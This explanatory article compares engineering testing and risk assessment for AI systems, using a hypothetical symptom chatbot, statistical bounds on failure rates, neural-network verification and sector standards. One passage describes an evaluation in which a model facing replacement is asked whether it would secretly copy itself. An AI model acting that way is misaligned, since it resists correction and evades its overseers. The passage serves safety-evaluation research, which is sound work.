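# Pre-deployment evaluation of AI systems: engineering-style testing compared with risk assessment

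## What do testing and risk assessment each ask about an AI system?

Pre-deployment evaluation examines how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves, and how it might affect people, before its developer releases it. Most of the methods come from two older traditions, engineering testing and risk assessment. Engineers test whether a system meets its requirements, while risk assessors estimate what harm it could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. A system can meet its requirements and still pose a high risk, because requirements cover only what people thought to specify.

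Engineering testing comes from software and aerospace, where a customer provides a specification and the supplier must show that the product meets it. Aviation still works this way. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) points out that regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle.

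Risk assessment comes from nuclear and chemical plants, whose operators had to estimate how often accidents would happen without waiting for them to occur. Khlaaf and West trace its formal version to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Every risk assessment needs a similar judgement about how much risk a society will tolerate, which experiments on a reactor can't provide.

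### The vocabulary of testing

A requirement states what a system must do, or how well, precisely enough that someone can check whether the system meets it. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A system can easily pass verification and fail validation, since a supplier may build exactly what the client specified when the client specified the wrong thing. Validation therefore requires knowledge of the user and the setting, which verification largely does not.

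Testing and risk assessment are both forms of evaluation, the broadest term in the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The outline describes testing as a repeatable procedure that measures some characteristic of a system, such as how many inputs from a fixed dataset it answers correctly. Testing is one of many evaluation methods, and a survey of user satisfaction is another. NIST and defence bodies refer to all these methods together as TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

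The meanings of the terms in the acronym TEVV are not fully settled. NIST was still inviting comment on them in August 2026, when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for designing assessments. Machine-learning developers also use "validation data" for the examples with which they tune a model during development, a sense unrelated to users' needs. The legal definitions in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act use the term in the same way.

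Every test result holds only within the system's operating conditions, meaning the inputs, users and surroundings its makers designed it for. A speech recogniser that does well with adults in quiet rooms may do badly with children in a car. Machine learning also changes what counts as passing a test. When a conventional program sorts a list wrongly, the code has a bug. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* that developers of AI systems measure the proportion of correct decisions rather than insisting that each one be correct. Requirements are therefore usually stated as rates, which any number of test cases can establish only with limited statistical confidence.

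### The vocabulary of risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for committees that draft safety standards, defines the basic terms of risk assessment. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the AI Act defines it in almost the same words. The probability depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event then occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

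Risk assessment is the process of identifying hazards, estimating their likelihood and severity, and judging whether the resulting risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC describe it as a loop. The assessor identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then the hazards at each stage of the product's life, and then estimates and judges the risk. If the risk is too high, the designers reduce it and the assessor repeats the process. Designers change the design first, then add guards and protective devices, and use warnings last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. Formal versions of the loop use event trees and fault trees, which are diagrams that break an accident into steps, each with its own probability.

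Risk assessment considers foreseeable misuse, in which ISO/IEC include uses that the supplier never intended but that follow from "readily predictable human behaviour". A tester who works only from the specification has no particular reason to test those uses.

### A symptom chatbot, examined twice

Suppose a company plans to release a phone app chatbot that advises people on symptoms. An adult describes what is wrong, and the chatbot asks a few questions and then recommends emergency care, an appointment with a doctor, or rest at home. The company rents the language model from a larger developer and adds instructions, a library of medical guidance, and a filter that removes drug doses. The product and its numbers are imaginary.

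The tester starts from the specification, which might require the chatbot to send at least 98% of emergencies to emergency care and never to name a dose. For verification, she runs 2,000 written cases on which a panel of doctors has agreed, counts the emergencies the chatbot misses, and tries many ways of asking about doses. For validation, she watches patients use the app at home, because real people leave out symptoms and misread advice. She reports her results as rates, each with its operating conditions, in this case adults writing in English about their own symptoms.

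The risk assessor starts with the people the system could hurt. One hazard is false reassurance, such as when the chatbot tells a man with a heart attack to rest. The assessor estimates how many users have an emergency, how often the chatbot misses one, how many of those users would otherwise have called an ambulance, and how many die or suffer lasting damage from the delay. The assessor also considers parents who ask about a baby, even though the app is for adults only. If the estimated harm is too high, the assessor proposes a measure, such as a fixed rule that shows the emergency number whenever anyone mentions chest pain, and then estimates the residual risk.

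The chatbot could pass its tests and still be unacceptable. If a million people consult it in a year and 1% of them have an emergency, the 2% miss rate that the specification allows would mean that 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200 people a year who needed to go to hospital were advised otherwise. How bad that is depends on what those 200 would have done without the chatbot, how many ignore its advice, and how many other people it sent to hospital in time, which the test cases don't cover. For the same reason, a chatbot that caught fewer than 98% of emergencies might still save lives if most of its users had nobody else to ask.

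### Models and systems, abilities and tendencies

The tester and the assessor must both examine the whole chatbot, not just the language model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. EU law makes the same distinction in a recital in *AI Act Documents*, which describes models as essential components of AI systems that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The chatbot's model is general-purpose, meaning that it can do many tasks and has no single intended use. The same model might also write advertising copy and debug code.

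The split divides knowledge between companies. NIST notes in its outline that the developer of a model knows it well but rarely learns how resellers and service providers will use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. People can also be misled if they take a result about the model for a result about the system. In NIST's example, an organisation that defines "security" as the security of the model alone will miss the infrastructure around it.

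The gap is widest for AI agents, systems in which surrounding software (a "scaffold") feeds information to a model and turns its text into actions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare two ways of presenting a model with the same situation. In a questionnaire, the model is told that its developers will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working in an office would instead receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, gossip and an email about an upgrade, and would have to work out for itself what was happening and how it could respond. They doubt that answers to the questionnaire predict what the agent would do, though they concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question still open.

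Another distinction is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried, and that its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. The distinction matters little for ordinary software, since a calculator that can add will do so whenever it is used to add. The chatbot's model, however, may be able to explain which household medicines make a fatal overdose but nearly always decline to. A capability test can show that the model has this knowledge, but the assessor also needs to know how often it gives the explanation, and to whom.

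*PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to act safely, which suggests that the two need separate measurements. Tendencies also need a different kind of scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Tidler, Prunty and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard models of test performance assume that more ability always means more success, whereas a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. It therefore measures whether a tendency falls within an "ideal band". The symptom chatbot, for example, would send people with heart attacks home if it had too little caution and send everyone with a headache to hospital if it had too much.

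Developers have only begun to measure tendencies. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, argues that risk assessment needs to measure both capabilities and tendencies, but it reports only one test of tendencies, which checks whether the model's statements contradict its own knowledge. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests of either kind were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

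### Where the two overlap

In practice the same people often do both jobs, and each job depends on the other. The level of risk determines how rigorous testing must be. Safety engineers use safety integrity levels, which set how often a protective function may fail when called upon. In the table that Khlaaf and West reproduce, level 1 allows failure on 1% to 10% of such occasions and level 4 on only 0.001% to 0.01%. The size of the hazard determines the level, and the engineers then have to show that the equipment reaches it. AI regulation follows similar logic. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* summarises the AI Act as imposing stricter rules where the risk is higher. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) reports that many respondents to a US government consultation likewise wanted independent evaluation to match the level of risk. ISO/IEC's international specification *Artificial intelligence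 — Testing of AI* also includes risk-based testing, which concentrates effort where failure would do the most harm.

Test results are used in turn to estimate risk. The 0.02 in the sum above is the miss rate that the tester measured. If the company adds the chest-pain rule, somebody has to test whether it works. Bengio and colleagues list benchmarks, model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm) among the methods of risk analysis, alongside probabilistic risk assessment and structured surveys of experts. Levene and colleagues draw risk management and TEVV as layers of one life cycle, with arrows in both directions.

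Testing and risk assessment produce different kinds of evidence. A test result records what a system did under particular conditions. It suits a yes-or-no finding, which NTIA sees as an advantage when checking a developer's claims. A risk estimate combines such observations with assumptions about people and events that nobody has yet observed, so it covers more than the tests did but is easier to get wrong. Developers may use both kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

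Khlaaf and West think much current AI evaluation has the strengths of neither testing nor risk assessment. They object that developers run general tests with no specific application in mind, and that the same developers decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision Khlaaf and West would leave to democratic deliberation. The objection about who decides applies both to a general-purpose model on its own and to a product like the chatbot, but the objection about general tests applies more strongly to the model, because the chatbot has a specification and a known population of users.

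### Effects that neither method easily reaches

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that nobody specified and that testing the parts separately cannot reveal. Suppose the chatbot's model correctly writes, "Chew 300 mg of aspirin and call an ambulance now." The filter, also correctly, deletes any sentence that contains a dose. Each part passes its own test, but the patient never sees the instruction to call an ambulance. Engineers usually manage complexity by testing units first and then their integration, but NIST warns that this is often difficult with AI systems because their components influence one another in many directions. The tester finds the fault only if one of her cases happens to trigger it, and the assessor finds it only if he thinks of the combination.

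A society-wide effect is a change across a population or an institution that no single interaction with the system reveals. If the chatbot is slightly too cautious, every answer may be defensible and meet the specification while emergency departments fill with mild complaints and people who have never used the app wait longer. The assessor can name this hazard but has little evidence with which to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues find evidence particularly sparse on risks that arise when AI systems interact with institutions such as healthcare. They call risks from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "systemic", whereas the AI Act uses that term only for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

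The older definitions fit such effects poorly. The ISO/IEC definition of harm covers a longer queue once someone's health suffers from it. It doesn't cover a clinic losing its triage skills because the app now does the triage, since that involves no injury to health, property or the environment. The guide also describes "safe" as protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, which leaves out any hazard that neither the tester nor the assessor has thought of.

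## How much can testing prove about a system?

Engineers test a system in stages, from its smallest parts to the finished product, and decide beforehand which results they will accept. This process finds many faults. The strength of the safety claim it supports depends largely on how many tests the engineers run and how closely those tests resemble real use. Engineers often cannot run enough tests to support a safety claim about the rarest and worst failures.

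### From requirements to acceptance

The engineers start with the requirements, such as the symptom chatbot's 98% target for emergencies, and divide them among the system's parts. For instance, the filter has to remove doses, and a fixed rule has to show the emergency number. In a practice they call tracing, the engineers record which part fulfils each requirement and which test checks it. They can then find requirements that no test covers, and code that isn't needed for any requirement and may do something nobody wanted.

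Unit tests check each part alone, for example by running the filter on a list of sentences about medicines. Integration tests combine the parts, and might reveal the deleted ambulance instruction. System tests run the whole app on a phone. Whenever developers repair a fault, testers rerun the earlier tests, because a repair can break something else. In acceptance testing, the customer or a regulator compares the results with the criteria everyone agreed on at the start.

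Testers also use coverage criteria to judge whether they have tested enough of the code. Suppose the fixed rule shows the emergency number if a message mentions chest pain or trouble breathing. A single message about chest pain executes every line of the rule, which satisfies the weakest criterion, statement coverage. Decision coverage also requires a message that doesn't trigger the rule. Both tests would pass even if a programmer had misspelled "breathing" in the rule, so that trouble breathing never triggered it. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), would expose the mistake because it requires a test in which trouble breathing alone triggers the rule. No coverage criterion would reveal that the programmer had left out a symptom the rule should include.

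In aviation, the severity of a possible failure determines how much verification a supplier must do. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels, and a safety assessment of the whole aircraft system sets the level before software verification starts. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the number of objectives at each level. The supplier meets these objectives through reviews and analysis as well as tests.

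| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check more of the work. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their level and to produce the records that prove they did.

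None of this yields a measured failure rate. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted that civil airliners had to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours of operation, but that this limit excluded software faults. The software standard of the time set no numerical limit either, because its drafters didn't trust any method of estimating software failure rates. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard behind safety integrity levels, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at the highest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate very low failure rates. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following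 the practices for a given level proves about the finished system.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a system passes every one of n tests. Let p be the probability that it fails on any one of them. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising. By convention, she counts anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising, so she solves

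(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, n tests would all pass less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but can't rule out a rate of 2%.

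Suppose that 1,000 of the tester's 2,000 written cases for the chatbot are emergencies, and that the chatbot misses 50 of them. The best estimate of its miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6.5%, so it clearly fails the 98% requirement. If the app attracts two million users a year and 1% have an emergency, the chatbot would miss about 1,000 of those 20,000 emergencies.

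If the chatbot misses none of the 1,000, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which still allows 60 missed emergencies a year. To lower that to one a year, the tester would need 60,000 cases without a miss, and doctors would have to agree on the right answer to each. It is much easier to establish that the chatbot meets the requirement of a miss rate no higher than 2%. Up to 12 misses in 1,000 would show this with 95% confidence. With 20 misses, the measured rate would be exactly 2%, but the true rate could well be higher.

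### Failures too rare to test for

Halving the upper bound on a system's failure probability takes twice as many failure-free tests, which becomes impossible in practice for systems that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, gives the example of an aircraft computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this limit fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

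As engineers find and fix faults, each further gain in reliability takes more testing, because the most frequent faults show up first and the rest are ever harder to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system, where almost twelve times as much testing improved the average time between failures less than fourfold.

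Littlewood and Strigini also used a Bayesian argument, treating probability as a degree of belief that evidence changes. An observer who starts out ignorant about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. An observer can be more confident only by starting with strong beliefs, which need their own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini didn't think the aviation target was absurd, though, since even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

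Driverless cars present the same difficulty. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher. This follows from the same 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

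Demonstrating safety takes more driving if the cars have a fatal crash, as real cars eventually will. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. More common events require far less driving. For reported injuries, the failure-free distance is only 3.9 million miles, which the same hundred cars could cover in two months. A larger fleet would also shorten the test. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But putting that many cars on the road is already a deployment, so the results would come too late to inform the decision to deploy.

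That has largely happened. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a statistically significant difference. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a significant result on deaths alone. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to cars with no deaths and uses the national average as the benchmark, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates.

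### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule assumes that the version under test is the version people will use, that the test cases are independent and representative of real use, and that the tester recognises every failure. Each of these assumptions could easily be false for the chatbot.

The company rents its language model, and the model's developer might update it a week after the tests. The 1,000 clean cases would then describe a program that is no longer in use, and the tester would have to start again from zero unless there was evidence that the update changed little. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairs cause the same problem. A fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so the tester has to rebuild confidence through failure-free running. Waymo combines miles from many software releases because separating them by release would leave too few miles for a comparison.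 The combined figure therefore describes the fleet's record better than it describes the latest release, which Waymo assesses separately through a safety case.

Unrepresentative test cases can cause a larger error. Suppose one in ten real emergencies comes from someone too confused to describe the symptoms clearly, the written cases include nobody like this, and the chatbot misses half of such people. It could pass all 1,000 tests and still miss 5% of real emergencies, or 1,000 a year instead of the 60 that the bound allows. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Waymo's comparison likewise covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it can't support a claim about freeways or blizzards. Developers of language models sometimes simulate real use to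 make their tests more representative.

Test cases aren't independent when they resemble one another too closely. If the tester produced her 1,000 emergencies by rewording 50 basic stories, and the chatbot treats every version of a story alike, she has in effect run only 50 tests. The upper bound becomes 3/50, or 6%, which would allow 1,200 missed emergencies a year.

Finally, a person or a program has to judge whether each answer was right. If a reviewer notices only half of the bad answers, a clean record supports a bound of 0.6% (120 missed emergencies a year) rather than 0.3% (60 a year). If the judge is a program that makes the same mistake as the chatbot, no number of tests will expose it. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether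 an output is correct.

### Evidence from outside the tests

Engineers have never relied on testing alone, and they answer the statistical argument by adding other evidence, some of it from the design. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should make a life-critical system easy to analyse from the beginning, with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways. Engineers can also arrange the rest of the system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that didn't allow safety-critical software to be assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure, which is a feasible test. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to reduce the overall risk further.

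Running several versions of a program tends to prevent fewer failures than it would if the versions failed independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. It gives a wrong answer only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p and they fail independently, this happens with a probability of about 3p², so three versions that each fail once in a million inputs would together fail about three times in a trillion. But programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because an input that is hard for one team is usually hard for the others. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

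A test long enough to confirm that redundant versions fail independently would also be long enough to measure the reliability of the whole system, so redundancy doesn't remove the original problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a year of testing would probably reveal no shared failures, and engineers who assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Still, *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that redundancy brings some improvement over a single version. For the chatbot, a second language model that checks the first would probably catch some errors, but both might miss the same heart attack if the patient mentions only an aching jaw.

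A formal proof can cover every possible input, so it doesn't rely on sampling, but it applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. Even if the company proved that the filter removes every number followed by "mg", the chatbot could still tell someone to take "two of the white tablets". Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs, but thought the description could still fail to match the world.

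Experience with earlier systems is weaker evidence about a new one than engineers tend to assume. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give a probability of 90%, which is weak support for a claim that a new system will fail only once in a billion hours. Even the 90% holds only if the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

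Combining all these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini judge that it often still falls short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. They think calculating the probability of design faults is useful because it can show how little anyone knows about a system before release. Some engineers would attach no probabilities to design faults, because the numbers invite self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. If the evidence can't support the requirement, they recommend either keeping the system out of service or openly accepting a weaker requirement, at least at first, as a social and political decision about risk.

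## Does engineering testing carry over to machine-learned systems?

Statistical testing carries over to machine learning almost unchanged. The 3/n rule, for example, applies to a traffic-sign classifier whether a programmer wrote its rules or an algorithm learned them. Evidence from inside the program, such as tracing and code coverage, mostly doesn't carry over. Aviation relied on that evidence because no feasible number of tests could show that failures were very rare. Regulators in aviation and other industries have therefore had to look for replacements, which work best for systems with one defined task, such as reading a scan.

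### What changes when a system learns from data

Developers train a stop-sign classifier on thousands of labelled photographs because nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a network, often millions of numbers, until the network's answers match most of the labels. The written requirements may still specify that the classifier recognise 99.9% of stop signs, but the training set replaces the part of the specification that defines a stop sign. A wrong label therefore has the same effect as a wrong requirement. If the set has no signs half covered in snow, a requirement is missing, and engineers can't find the gap by tracing requirements to parameters because no particular parameter is responsible for snow.

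Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because the network runs the same arithmetic on every photograph, so testing a single photograph executes nearly every line of code. The output depends on how the network's neurons respond. In the most common design, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to test. Some researchers have proposed counting how many neurons the tests activate at least once. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that generating tests to raise this count exposed fewer defects and produced less natural images.

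Small changes to an input can also flip the output. This happens in ordinary software too, but the tester can usually read the threshold in the specification and test on both sides of it. Nobody chose the boundaries of a learned classifier, so the tester can't look them up. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. Random camera noise rarely has this effect, and a representative test would count the cases in which it does. The danger is greatest when an attacker chooses the change, because they can search for inputs that random sampling almost never finds.

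### Proving that a label can't change

Formal verification can rule out such changes around a particular image. Suppose a network gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest. Let x₀ be an image that it labels correctly as c, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any colour value. The network is robust at x₀ if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j and every image x with |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

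Here f_c(x) is the score for label c, and xᵢ is the i-th colour value in the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If each may change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are as many as 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, possible images. That is too many to check one by one, so a solver has to reason about all of them at once.

Most leading solvers calculate bounds on each neuron's output and pass them through the network. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, while the second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the solver has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose. The solver then splits the problem by the sign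 of x. When x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero, and when x is negative, the first does. The sum is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. Each split can double the number of cases, so solvers gain an advantage by finding tighter bounds and splitting less.

The annual competition for these solvers gives each one a network, a property and a time limit within which to prove the property or produce a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The table shows the winner's results on some of the 2026 problems, and results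 on other networks from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Network's task | Year | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 2026 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 2026 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
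| Small photographs, 100 labels | 2026 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 2025 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 2025 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state properties that cover whole regions of the sky. The largest network in the table looks easier to verify than it is, because some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The results for small photographs make verification look harder than it is, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed those problems, removed images that a simple method could already prove robust.

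A robustness proof doesn't show that the label is right, and making networks easier to prove robust tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network labels 83.5% of the test images correctly, but a solver could prove it robust to changes of up to two colour steps on only 66.0%. Another, trained for changes of up to eight steps, labels 57.2% correctly and is provably robust to such changes on 35.5%. Networks trained for accuracy alone label more than 95% of the same images correctly. For a system that nobody is likely to attack, giving up that much accuracy would probably cause more errors than it prevents.

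Solvers also have bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed solver, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another source of error. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not quite hold for the hardware in a car.

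These methods don't scale to large language models. Those models are transformers, which multiply together values that all depend on the input, and this makes tight bounds harder to calculate. The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions or more. Researchers are working on the problem of size, for example in *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026). That problem is probably easier to solve than the problem of specification.

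One example is a set of competition problems about classifiers that screen sentences, including medical questions put to chatbots. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network of about 4,000 parameters classifies. The developers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The solver had to prove that every point in the box gets the same label or find a counterexample. In 2025 the winner settled all 1,080 problems, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a patient's own wording might fall outside the box. A chatbot's replies are even harder to verify, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harmless advice.

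### How industries adapted their standards

Car makers already had a standard for faulty parts, ISO 26262, but a driving system can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, for instance if its camera mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses these cases. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or narrowing its operating conditions, for example by disabling it in heavy rain. They look for unknown ones through varied road tests and randomised simulations, and continue until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

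Engineers can estimate how often new kinds of scenario will turn up, even though they can't count the kinds nobody has met. The Good–Turing rule estimates the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters so far. If a test fleet records 10,000 encounters and 50 kinds appear only once, the next encounter has about a 1 in 200 chance of being of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort encounters into kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

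UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but sets no minimum mileage. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that developers have to consider, and it requires them to check after release whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. If the case assumes that a car misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, the company has to collect data that could prove this wrong. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on training data and AI errors in road vehicles.

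The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance" because DO-178C depends on engineers being able to trace code to requirements. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions precisely and show that the data are accurate and cover those conditions. Applicants must keep test data separate from training data, document how they trained the network, and confirm that it still behaves as intended after conversion for the aircraft's computer. The paper covers systems that assist or work with people, and networks that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications.

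Formal verification can supply part of this evidence. Collins Aerospace contributed the networks in the table that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One property requires that a reading showing more wear never lengthens the estimate. Engineers can state this property without knowing the right estimate for any part, and each counterexample gives them a specific fault to repair.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI for a stated use, often by comparing it with a device already on the market. If the manufacturer later retrains the system, the old version's test results may no longer apply. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system and test it, and assesses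 the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a scan reader might add images from a new type of scanner, provided that the retrained version still detects a specified share of tumours. The tests stop being informative if the manufacturer keeps trying versions on the same test images until one passes by luck.

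### A strong validation: breast screening in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard there. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest. The trial tested radiologists and software working together, as they would in a clinic.

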